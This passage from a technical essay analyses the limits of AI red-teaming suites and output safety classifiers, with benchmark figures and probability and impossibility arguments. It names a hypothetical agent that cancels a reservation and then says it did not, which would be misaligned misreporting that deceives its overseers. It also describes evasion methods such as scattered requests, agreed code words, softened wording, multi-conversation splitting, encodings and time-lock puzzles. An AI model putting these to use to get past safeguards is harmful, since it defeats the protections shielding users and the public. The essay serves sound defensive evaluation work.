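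The choice of objectives matters just as much. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teaming tends to cover a narrow range of risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. Automation can make this worse, because a harm with a clear yes-or-no test is much easier to put into a suite than one that depends on context, as in the conversations with distressed users that Microsoft's team tested by hand.

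### Testing agents

These limits matter more when a model can act. Suppose the library upgrades its chatbot to an agent that can reserve books and cancel reservations. A user asks it to cancel somebody else's reservation, and the agent sends the cancellation but replies that it isn't allowed to. A scorer that reads only the reply will record a refusal. It can also make the opposite error, recording a successful attack when the agent says it has cancelled a reservation but has done nothing.

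In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security, compared PyRIT's abilities with their earlier guide to testing agents, which covers twelve categories of threat. The alliance rated PyRIT ready for production use in the basic tasks of sending prompts in bulk, holding adversarial conversations, converting prompts, scoring replies and keeping records.

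It found larger gaps in observing what agents do. PyRIT could test what a model wrote about using a tool, but not whether the agent had used it. It also could not track the agent's *state*, which includes its stored memories, current role and permissions. One of the alliance's test plans tries to persuade a model that somebody once gave it special permission. PyRIT can record whether the model's reply accepts the false claim, but not whether the agent has stored the claim and will act on it the next day.

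PyRIT can keep a conversation going for many turns, but the alliance found no built-in way to detect an agent drifting away from its rules, so a tester would have to look for the drift in the logs. The alliance also found no support for testing how several agents behave together. It rated PyRIT's support at 80% for testing an agent's responses to prompts and 40% for checking the whole system. These figures are judgements about features, so they don't measure the share of real weaknesses PyRIT would find.

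The assessment is better evidence about PyRIT's basic design than about its current version. It gives no version number and calls attacks "orchestrators", a term Microsoft's documentation had dropped by August 2025. Version 1.0, with a new memory system, came out a few weeks after the assessment. Some of the criticisms also look too broad. The alliance says that PyRIT tests only a single target, but according to Microsoft's guide, one attack can have several. PyRIT may well still be unable to follow a group of agents as they influence one another, since that takes more than support for several targets.

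Microsoft had already begun to fill the gap on tool use with separate products built on PyRIT. In November 2025, it described new features of its hosted AI Red Teaming Agent, which can give the agent under test simulated tools containing invented sensitive data (Microsoft, 2025). To test for prohibited actions, the software drafts a list of things the agent must not do, and a person has to confirm the list before the test runs. The software then checks both the agent's replies and the output of its tools.

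Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes another such tool, RAMPART, which lets engineers write safety tests for an agent in the same form as ordinary software tests and run them whenever they change the product. It can check which tools the agent used and what side effects followed. Because an agent may behave differently each time, engineers can use RAMPART to repeat a test and require, for example, safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. Its most mature tests are for prompt injection.

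With either product, the library could catch an agent that cancels a reservation and denies doing so. Neither announcement describes a way to detect slow drift over long tasks, so the alliance's finding about drift is harder to address. Checking actions also has the same limit as the rubric, because a person still decides which actions are forbidden and how many unsafe runs out of a hundred are acceptable.

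### How far extensions and free wording help

The limits of automated suites are not fixed. Anyone can add a converter, attack or scorer to PyRIT. According to Microsoft's guide, research papers describe hundreds of attacks, many of which would fit the toolkit, and Microsoft invites people to contribute them. RAMPART can turn a red-teamer's discovery, such as the book-cover trick, into a permanent test.

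Extending known attacks to new targets works well when a weakness has been found in one place but not tested for in another, which is common. Microsoft says that a prompt injection that works on one product often works on others with small changes, and that such lessons tend to stay inside individual test reports. Extension helps much less with attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

A suite that uses an attacker model is even less limited, because the model can write any message and may find an approach that no programmer implemented. The rule that a suite never tries an unlisted strategy is therefore strictly true only of fixed lists and recombinations. In the library test, the attacker model could produce an argument that the tester who set it up didn't expect.

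Attacker models don't explore everything they could write. In *PersonaTeaming*, attacker models that adopted a character had a higher attack success rate than the comparison methods while keeping the prompts varied. This supports the case for free wording, since a simple change to the instructions made the attacker more effective. It also suggests that the attackers without characters had been missing approaches that worked, even though they could have written the same messages.

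An attacker model connected only to a chat window can word its messages freely, but it can't carry out attacks that involve more than text, such as uploading a photograph or planting a document. Testers can give it those abilities, but only if they think to do so.

It doesn't help with the scorer either, and can even lead the search away from a serious flaw. If the library's chatbot reveals someone's borrowing history, the only feedback the attacker model gets is that it has not yet obtained the murderer's name. It may then abandon the approach that exposed the private data. The tester could add a broader question, such as whether the reply breaks any of the library's rules. That would catch this leak if the rules mention borrowing records, but every reply would be harder to score.

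## How output classifiers are built and what they leave out

An output classifier does much the same job as the scorer in an automated suite, but it has to be quick because a user is waiting. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant mainly to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

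### From written rules to a trained classifier

The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Its chemistry rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

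Anthropic then generates examples from the rules. A language model not trained to refuse writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out any refusals.

Software then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Each variant keeps the original's label because the meaning stays the same. A language model also generates new attacks, some of them spread over several messages, from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds harmless queries from contractors to reduce false alarms. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more examples and more kinds of variation.

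Finally, Anthropic trains existing language models further on all this material. The first version had one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier would see only the coded reply.

### Stopping a reply midway

A language model generates one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots usually display the text as they generate it, so a classifier that waited for the complete reply would act too late. The output classifier instead gives a new score after every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful.

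Suppose the library adds a classifier of this kind, with a threshold of 0.5, to stop its chatbot naming murderers. The score is 0.02 after "I enjoyed this one". It rises to 0.8 after "and the murderer turns out to be", so the reply stops before the name.

Each training example has a single label for the whole reply, and training penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its score and that label. At first, the penalty uses each token's own score, which keeps training stable. Over the first three-quarters of training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace that score with the highest score so far in the reply. This matches how the classifier works in use, since a lower score later can't undo a decision to stop the reply.

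The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the system to block at most an extra 0.5% of ordinary conversations with several messages. Errors in the surrounding software can also weaken the defence. During one trial, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

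### What changed in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers hid a forbidden request by scattering pieces of it through a longer, harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer in code words or riddles that made sense only to someone who had read the request. In the library, a reader and the chatbot might call each suspect by the name of a fruit. A classifier that sees only the reply "It was the pear" can't tell that it names the murderer.

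These tricks also make the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues found this variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could discover tricks that damage the answers less.

The 2026 version uses an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply together with the conversation. It first checks the request alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens, together with the request. The team didn't need to train it specially, because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. Human attackers found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, but the system took 50% more compute to run.

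To save compute, the team put a lightweight classifier in front of the more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the second classifier.

In the final design, the classifier that needs less computation is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

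The probe's training averages the scores over sixteen tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. It also gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, because harmful and harmless replies often begin alike. For example, "I enjoyed this one" can open a spoiler or a simple recommendation, so ordinary training would push its score towards 50%. With the weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

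In the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to the exchange classifier. The final score for those was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On recorded attacks, the combination did better than either part alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. But exchanges that the probe scores as safe never reach the classifier, so the classifier can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses.

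### Three ways to miss a harmful reply

The library's classifier has only the rule about murderers, and a spoiler can still get through in three ways.

The rule may not cover it. If the chatbot gives away the end of a love story, the classifier has no reason to object.

An output classifier may miss a reply whose wording is unlike its training examples. For example, if a classifier is trained to block spoilers for a murder mystery and every training example names the murderer outright, it may pass a reply that hints at the gardener by asking who waters the roses.

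The spoiler may also be spread over several exchanges. Over a week, a reader asks whether the vicar could drive, who was in Paris and which glove was missing. Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they rule out all but one suspect.

The library can fix the gap in its rules by adding a rule, and can handle the unfamiliar wording by adding more varied examples, but neither change does much about the week of innocent questions.

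### Harms missing from the rules

Most of the evidence comes from *guard models*, classifiers that developers publish for others to use. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, has a fixed list of 14 categories. Users can switch a category off, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that structural changes to the list require retraining.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 on jailbreak messages. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, was zero. Many of the messages tell a model to ignore its instructions. That is not violent or hateful in itself, and none of the guard's 14 categories covers it. The paper calls the result "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure". Used as an output classifier, the same guard could still block a reply that falls into one of its categories.

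Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, wrote 543 test conversations with rules well outside the usual lists, such as a ban on offering discounts. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Allen AI, averaged an F1 score of 80.0% on six ordinary safety tests but scored 20.9% on this one. Llama Guard 3 fell from 72.1% to 13.1%, even though the team had added a custom category explaining the new rules.

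Missing categories explain only part of the fall. The test is also hard, because some conversations require counting or several steps of reasoning and some policies contain dozens of rules. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no training as a guard, scored 60.7% on the same test. Most of the rules concern business practice, so a guard that overlooks an unauthorised discount may still be good at catching weapons advice.

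*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an example more closely related to safety, based on rules from the International Baccalaureate, a school programme. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught an average of 2.5% of the violations across three risk categories. LLM Guard caught 61% with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so many of them were detectable.

Some classifiers generalise to harm taxonomies they weren't trained on. *PolicyMem* (2026) trained a system on four taxonomies at a time and tested it on a fifth, and performance stayed strong on all five. However, published taxonomies share many subjects, so the four used in training probably covered most of the harms in the fifth. The result is therefore more encouraging for a company whose rules resemble other companies' rules than for one worried about a new kind of harm.

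### Unfamiliar wording

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 started lower and fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

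The comparison is flawed because over a third of the public prompts were harmless, while almost all the new ones were meant to be refused. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores better on the public set. This difference explains most of the 26-point fall for the larger version of Llama Guard 3, which caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts in the whole test. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of harmful prompts overall, so its fall is real. Young also wrote the new prompts himself, and some are arguably harmless. He can't tell whether Qwen3Guard did worse on the new prompts because it had seen the public ones in training or because it had trouble with the new style.

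Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, isolates the effect of wording. He took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same intent. He recorded which versions the model Gemma 4 answered at least once in eight tries and which the guards flagged. Each guard's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

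| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that Gemma 4 answered | 340 | 71 | 12 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The guards did best on blunt requests, which Gemma almost always refused anyway. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Depending on the guard, between 153 and 321 of these went undetected. For 86% of the 344, two graders agreed that at least one of Gemma's answers was harmful, so the softer wording had not made most of the requests harmless.

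Probes did no better in Karne's test, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal signals than its final output. Two probes and a similar detector each missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests. Gemma's activations represented the softer requests as less harmful, so detectors that read those activations also underestimated the harm.

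Karne's result suggests that putting a probe in front of another classifier helps less when both respond to blunt language. It doesn't refute Anthropic's design, because his guards and probes checked only the request, while Anthropic's also check the reply, which may be explicit even when the request is vague. Karne also trained his probes on 3,000 general prompts, without the many variations Anthropic used.

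Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request, and its recall on unseen indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. But it now flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. When he added harmless requests in all three styles to the training data, recall was 89% and the false-positive rate on indirect harmless requests fell to 1.1%. Anthropic's method of varying both allowed and forbidden examples should help for the same reason.

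Anthropic's own results support this. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 attacks that used techniques and text changes left out of the variation step. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. All the attacks sought answers to the same ten chemical-weapons questions, so the test shows that the classifiers can recognise a familiar subject when it is presented in a new way.

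Other guards' scores vary widely with the source of the data, so a score on one collection is a poor guide to performance on another. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 score of 87.54% for a small guard trained and tested on data from the same collection, and 82.07% on the same test after training on a different collection. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* found that a detector's F1 score fell from 0.721 to 0.004 when the attacks came from a new source.

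### Harm spread over several exchanges

Few measurements of this problem exist. Some of the people who attacked Anthropic's first version split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, but the most successful attempts mainly used rewording and very long answers. Hoover and colleagues included violations that develop over several messages and cite them as one reason for Llama Guard 3's low score.

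The exchange classifier should help when all the pieces are in one conversation, but it can't connect questions asked in separate conversations, from different accounts or on another company's chatbot. Better training on single replies won't solve this either, because each reply is harmless by itself. If the library blocked every question about whether the vicar could drive, it would disrupt many innocent conversations to prevent one spoiler.

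Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. This could expose someone experimenting with jailbreaks, but a user whose questions all look harmless would never set them off.

### Classifiers that read the policy

The main solution proposed for missing rules is a classifier that reads the policy each time it judges a message. It can apply a new rule to the next message, whereas with Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain before the rule takes effect.

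In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, which anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they interpret whatever policy a developer supplies. The library could replace its rule about murderers with one against revealing how any novel ends, and the new rule would immediately cover the love story.

This approach works fairly well. DynaGuard, a policy-reading guard built by Hoover and colleagues, scored 73.1% on the test where Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, even though none of the test's rules had appeared in DynaGuard's training. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer guard whose larger version correctly named the complete set of broken rules in 77.1% of 1,000 examples, half of which broke none. Even with policies of 51 to 100 rules, it was 88.4% accurate at judging whether any rule had been broken. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), reasoning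 before the verdict improved results on custom policies by 3 to 4%.

A guard that receives a policy doesn't necessarily follow it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave that verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a specialist guard model, gave it only 36% of the time. Changing the order of the rules, which should have made no difference, reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%.

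The policy clearly had some influence, because all three models flagged almost nothing when the researchers removed it entirely. But the models also seem to have relied partly on ideas of harm from their training. In the deletion test, this led to unnecessary blocking. It could also make a guard miss violations of a new rule against something that usually looks harmless. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing guard, but *SingGuard* (2026) likewise warns that adding a policy to the instructions doesn't guarantee a model will adapt. Its remedy is to train on the same content under different policies, so that the correct answer depends on the rules supplied.

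Giving a classifier a written policy doesn't stop wording from affecting its results. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given such a policy, was the least sensitive to phrasing but still missed 41% of the indirect requests. A policy also doesn't let a classifier see other conversations.

Which rules are missing therefore depends on whoever writes the policy. This is an improvement, because a person can add a rule in minutes once someone notices it's missing. But if nobody at the library thinks of borrowing records, a policy about spoilers won't protect those records. A catch-all rule against "anything harmful" would cover more, but it would leave the classifier to decide what counts as harm, which the policy was meant to settle.

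In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this dependence on the policy's author. They randomly removed categories from the list in a guard's instructions, then rewarded the guard for recognising that an example was harmful but not on the list, and for suggesting a name for the missing category. They report that this improved detection of unlisted risks by 52.6%. But the researchers already knew the missing categories and had prepared lists of acceptable names for them, so the test can't show how the guard would handle a harm nobody has thought of.

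Policy-reading classifiers also have practical drawbacks. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every verdict right on 46.3% of test items when it had to apply several policies at once. This measure is demanding because one wrong verdict fails the whole item. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better and may be worth building for complex risks.

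The models are also too slow and expensive to check everything. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, and smaller, faster classifiers choose which content it examines. The library's new rule would therefore not be applied to a reply that the smaller classifier did not pass on, and changing what that classifier looks for could require retraining it after all.

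## What probability and theory say about the limits

The gaps in suites and classifiers compound. A suite reports a real weakness only if every stage of the test works, so its chance of doing so is a product:

*chance that the suite includes that type of attack × chance that the attack then succeeds within the budget × chance that the scorer then recognises the success*

If the three values were, hypothetically, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, their product would be 0.43. The suite would then miss more than half of the real weaknesses, even though none of the values looks alarming.

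A bigger budget mostly buys more attempts, which raises the 0.8. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 160 attempts and a 96% chance in 320. But that doubling raises the whole product only to 0.52, and with the scorer at 0.9, even unlimited attempts can't raise it above 0.54. Adding enough new attack types to raise the 0.6 to 0.8 would help more, bringing the product to 0.58. Extra attempts also give the scorer more successes to detect, which helps if its errors are random but not if it misses a whole class of failure, as the library's scorer did with the leaked borrowing records.

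The share of all harm that a classifier blocks can be estimated by multiplying the share its rules cover by its recall within those rules. If the rules cover 70% of harm and recall is 95%, both invented figures, the classifier blocks 67% of all harm. A company that publishes only the 95% makes its classifier look much more effective than that. The estimate is slightly low, since it counts everything outside the rules as missed and some classifiers catch harms they weren't trained on.

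A company that uses both an attack suite and an output classifier can't assume that multiplying their miss rates gives the share of weaknesses that escape both. In these examples the suite misses 57% of weaknesses and the classifier misses a third of harm. If each weakness led to one kind of harmful reply and the two tools failed independently, about 19% of weaknesses would escape both. But the same people may write the suite's objectives and the classifier's rules, so the tools may miss the same weaknesses. If every weakness that escapes the classifier also escapes the suite, a third would escape both. Karne found a similar overlap between guard models and Gemma's own refusals, which both responded mainly to blunt wording.

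### What a clean test proves

Suppose a suite makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

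If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool of 100 million variants all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that would succeed is about 0.3%. Up to 300,000 variants could still work within that bound, and an attacker needs only one. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million random draws without a success.

This assumes that every variant had the same chance of selection. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, drew 1,000 variants for FAR.AI from a pool of roughly this size, but spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies. The chances were therefore equal only if every strategy has the same number of variants. Each strategy also got only about 43 draws, and if all 43 fail, the bound for that strategy is about 7%.

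The figure of 300,000 is also correct only if each variant always works or never works. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so with one try per variant, the bound applies to the average chance of success. A clean run is compatible with 300,000 variants that always work, or with each of the 100 million working three times in a thousand. If the scorer misses some successes, the bound is higher still.

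Nothing follows about attacks outside the pool, such as the library's book-cover trick if the suite sends only text.

The rule of three also doesn't apply to the chemist who tests the homework chatbot by hand, because she chooses each attempt based on the last one. Fifty failed attacks by a skilled person may well be stronger evidence of safety than fifty failed attacks drawn at random, since she tries what she thinks is most likely to work. But the formula can't be used to calculate how much stronger, or to estimate the risk from attacks she didn't think of.

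### Rare failures at scale

Even a random test can miss harmful replies that occur in use if it is much smaller than the product's traffic. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A chatbot that answers a million queries a day will produce one such reply a day on average.

Failures also tend to cluster in a few queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If a product receives queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

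1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose one query in 10,000 makes the model fail half the time and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 5% chance of showing any failure. A deployment with 100,000 queries will receive about ten of the dangerous ones and fail about five times.

Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from a test in which nothing went wrong. Two queries that were both refused may have very different elicitation probabilities, say 2% and one in a billion, and a probability as high as 2% is a warning. They estimate the probability for every test query and keep the ten highest. They convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*), because statistical theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line from the top 1% and top 0.1% of queries gives an estimate for the top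 0.001%, which a small test would probably never contain.

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of just the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

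A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the true probability behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is much lower than the probability that the model gives any useful answer. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular chatbots receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who rewrites a query after every refusal breaks that assumption, so these forecasts suit careless misuse better than determined attack.

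An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating the same query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The exact percentages are less certain than they look because an automated scorer judged the answers. A scorer that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, over 10,000 tries, report at least one harmful answer to 63% of the questions even if there were none.

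Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. An answer that is a thousand times more likely in the altered model counts as a thousandth of an answer. This gave similar estimates with ten to twenty times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording can change a question's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording reveals little about another.

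The shortcut needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that testers can reach only through prompts, and reports estimates for twelve models. The paper measured excessive use of computing resources, so it is still unclear whether the method works as well for dangerous advice.

Developers can also test on more realistic queries. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model in place of the old one. Over about 1.3 million conversations, its estimates of the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a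 million. OpenAI concludes that it still needs red-teaming, which looks for such failures directly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rarity causes a different problem for classifiers, which is that most of their alarms can be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier with a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% monitors a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 78 of the harmful exchanges and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,077 alarms are correct.

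The *base-rate fallacy*, known long before chatbots, is the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare its target is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes it as a problem in detecting network intrusions and malware, and recommends discussing false positives in relation to the number of harmless items, so that readers can see how much work the alarms create.

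The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds of harm before the alarm, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Here the odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999 and the ratio is 78, so the odds that an alarm is true are about 1 to 128. For half of the alarms to be true, the ratio would have to be 9,999, and at the same recall the classifier could flag only 78 of every million harmless exchanges. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives the same limit for tools that predict violent crime, where a false alarm may keep somebody in jail.

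When attacks are rare, even a detector that usually scores them above other runs can raise mostly false alerts. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector scored a successful attack higher than a run without one 88% of the time, a respectable result on a common measure. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold that caught 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

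The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless material being screened. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless runs most easily mistaken for attacks. With attacks still at 2% of runs, 11.7% of alerts would be correct if all the other runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A chemistry classifier that rarely flags requests for recipes could therefore still flag many harmless questions from chemistry students.

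How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If it blocks the reply, the company in the invented example loses replies in 1% of harmless exchanges. It might accept that to prevent 78 serious ones. If a person reads every alarm, at one minute each, the million exchanges create about 168 hours of work. Closing accounts automatically would be far worse, because over 99% of the alarms come from harmless exchanges.

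A further check on the flagged exchanges can help a great deal. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which are also invented figures, it would keep 74 of the true alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so more than 40% of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, but a harmless question about poisons that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely than most harmless questions to trigger another.

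The low base rate also makes missed harmful exchanges very hard to find. In the example, the classifier passed 989,923 exchanges, of which 22 were harmful, or about one in 45,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of these at random has only about a 20% chance of finding even one harmful exchange. If the reviewer finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 297 missed exchanges, nearly three times the actual total of harmful exchanges. The company would therefore learn almost nothing about its classifier's recall from even a large random review.

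### Proofs that some filters must fail

Better data and larger tests might reduce the problems described so far, but some theorists argue that no improvement can make certain filters reliable. Their results are mathematical, so the conclusions depend entirely on the premises.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues begin *LLM Censorship* (2023) with Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can identify every malicious program that a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to replies of limited length. They treat it as a sign that the problem is difficult, and note that malware has been hard to recognise in practice.

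Their main theorem does cover replies of limited length. It has three premises:

- The model can apply any reversible disguise that a user describes, such as a code.
- A disguised text counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can undo the disguise.
- The filter judges only the reply, without knowing which disguises the user can undo.

Under these premises, a consistent filter must allow every reply or none, because any harmless-looking reply could be a forbidden one in disguise. If a reader and the library's chatbot have agreed on a code, "We close at six" might stand for the murderer's name. To rule that out, the filter would have to block "We close at six" for everybody.

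The argument is valid, but few companies would hold a filter to that standard. They want it to stop most harmful replies while allowing nearly all harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The premise that the filter sees only the reply is also avoidable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover filters that consider the request as well as the reply, or that read the model's internal signals. Anthropic's current system does both. But the first premise has become more realistic since 2023, when models often made mistakes in following complicated instructions.

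A separate argument in the same paper concerns harm spread over several conversations, like the week of innocent questions about the vicar. In the extreme case, a user could extract a forbidden text one tiny piece at a time through a long series of answers. But the user must know what to ask for and how to put the answers together. Someone who already knows that much may gain little from the model, though in other cases the missing pieces could be exactly what they need.

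A newer set of results comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) released them as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, and the final version is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). The theorem about filters on requests has these premises:

- The filter uses much less computation than the model.
- It works from outside, without access to the model's internals.
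- Innocent requests are highly varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that somebody can make quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that the result can look exactly like an innocent request to any filter too fast to solve the puzzle. More training data wouldn't help, because the filter lacks the computation to detect any difference.

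They prove that there is a model for which every such filter fails. They construct that model to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds, and in the 2025 version they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They respond that an outside filter ought to work whatever model is behind it, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good reply to a regulator who hopes to certify a filter without examining the model, but a weaker one to a developer who wants to protect a single model and can test how it behaves. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for every filter-based system, which goes further than the theorem.

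The result for output filters rests on different premises. The filter may see both the request and the reply, and may even use more computation than the model. But the harm in a reply appears only later, in the world, and working it out can take far more computation than the filter has. Under these premises, Ball and colleagues show that, for some model and some measure of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from safe ones. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

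This is a reasonable worry about advice whose consequences nobody can foresee. It is weaker for chemical weapons, where an expert can usually recognise dangerous instructions by reading them. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For the worry to apply, the user must also be able to extract the hidden harm by doing computation that the filter couldn't.

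In small experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written, and between 66% and 88% when the researchers disguised them with simple encodings. This confirms that a weak filter can miss something a stronger model could read. The experiments don't test the theorem, which concerns disguises that no training could teach a filter to detect, because training the guard on these encodings might well fix the problem.

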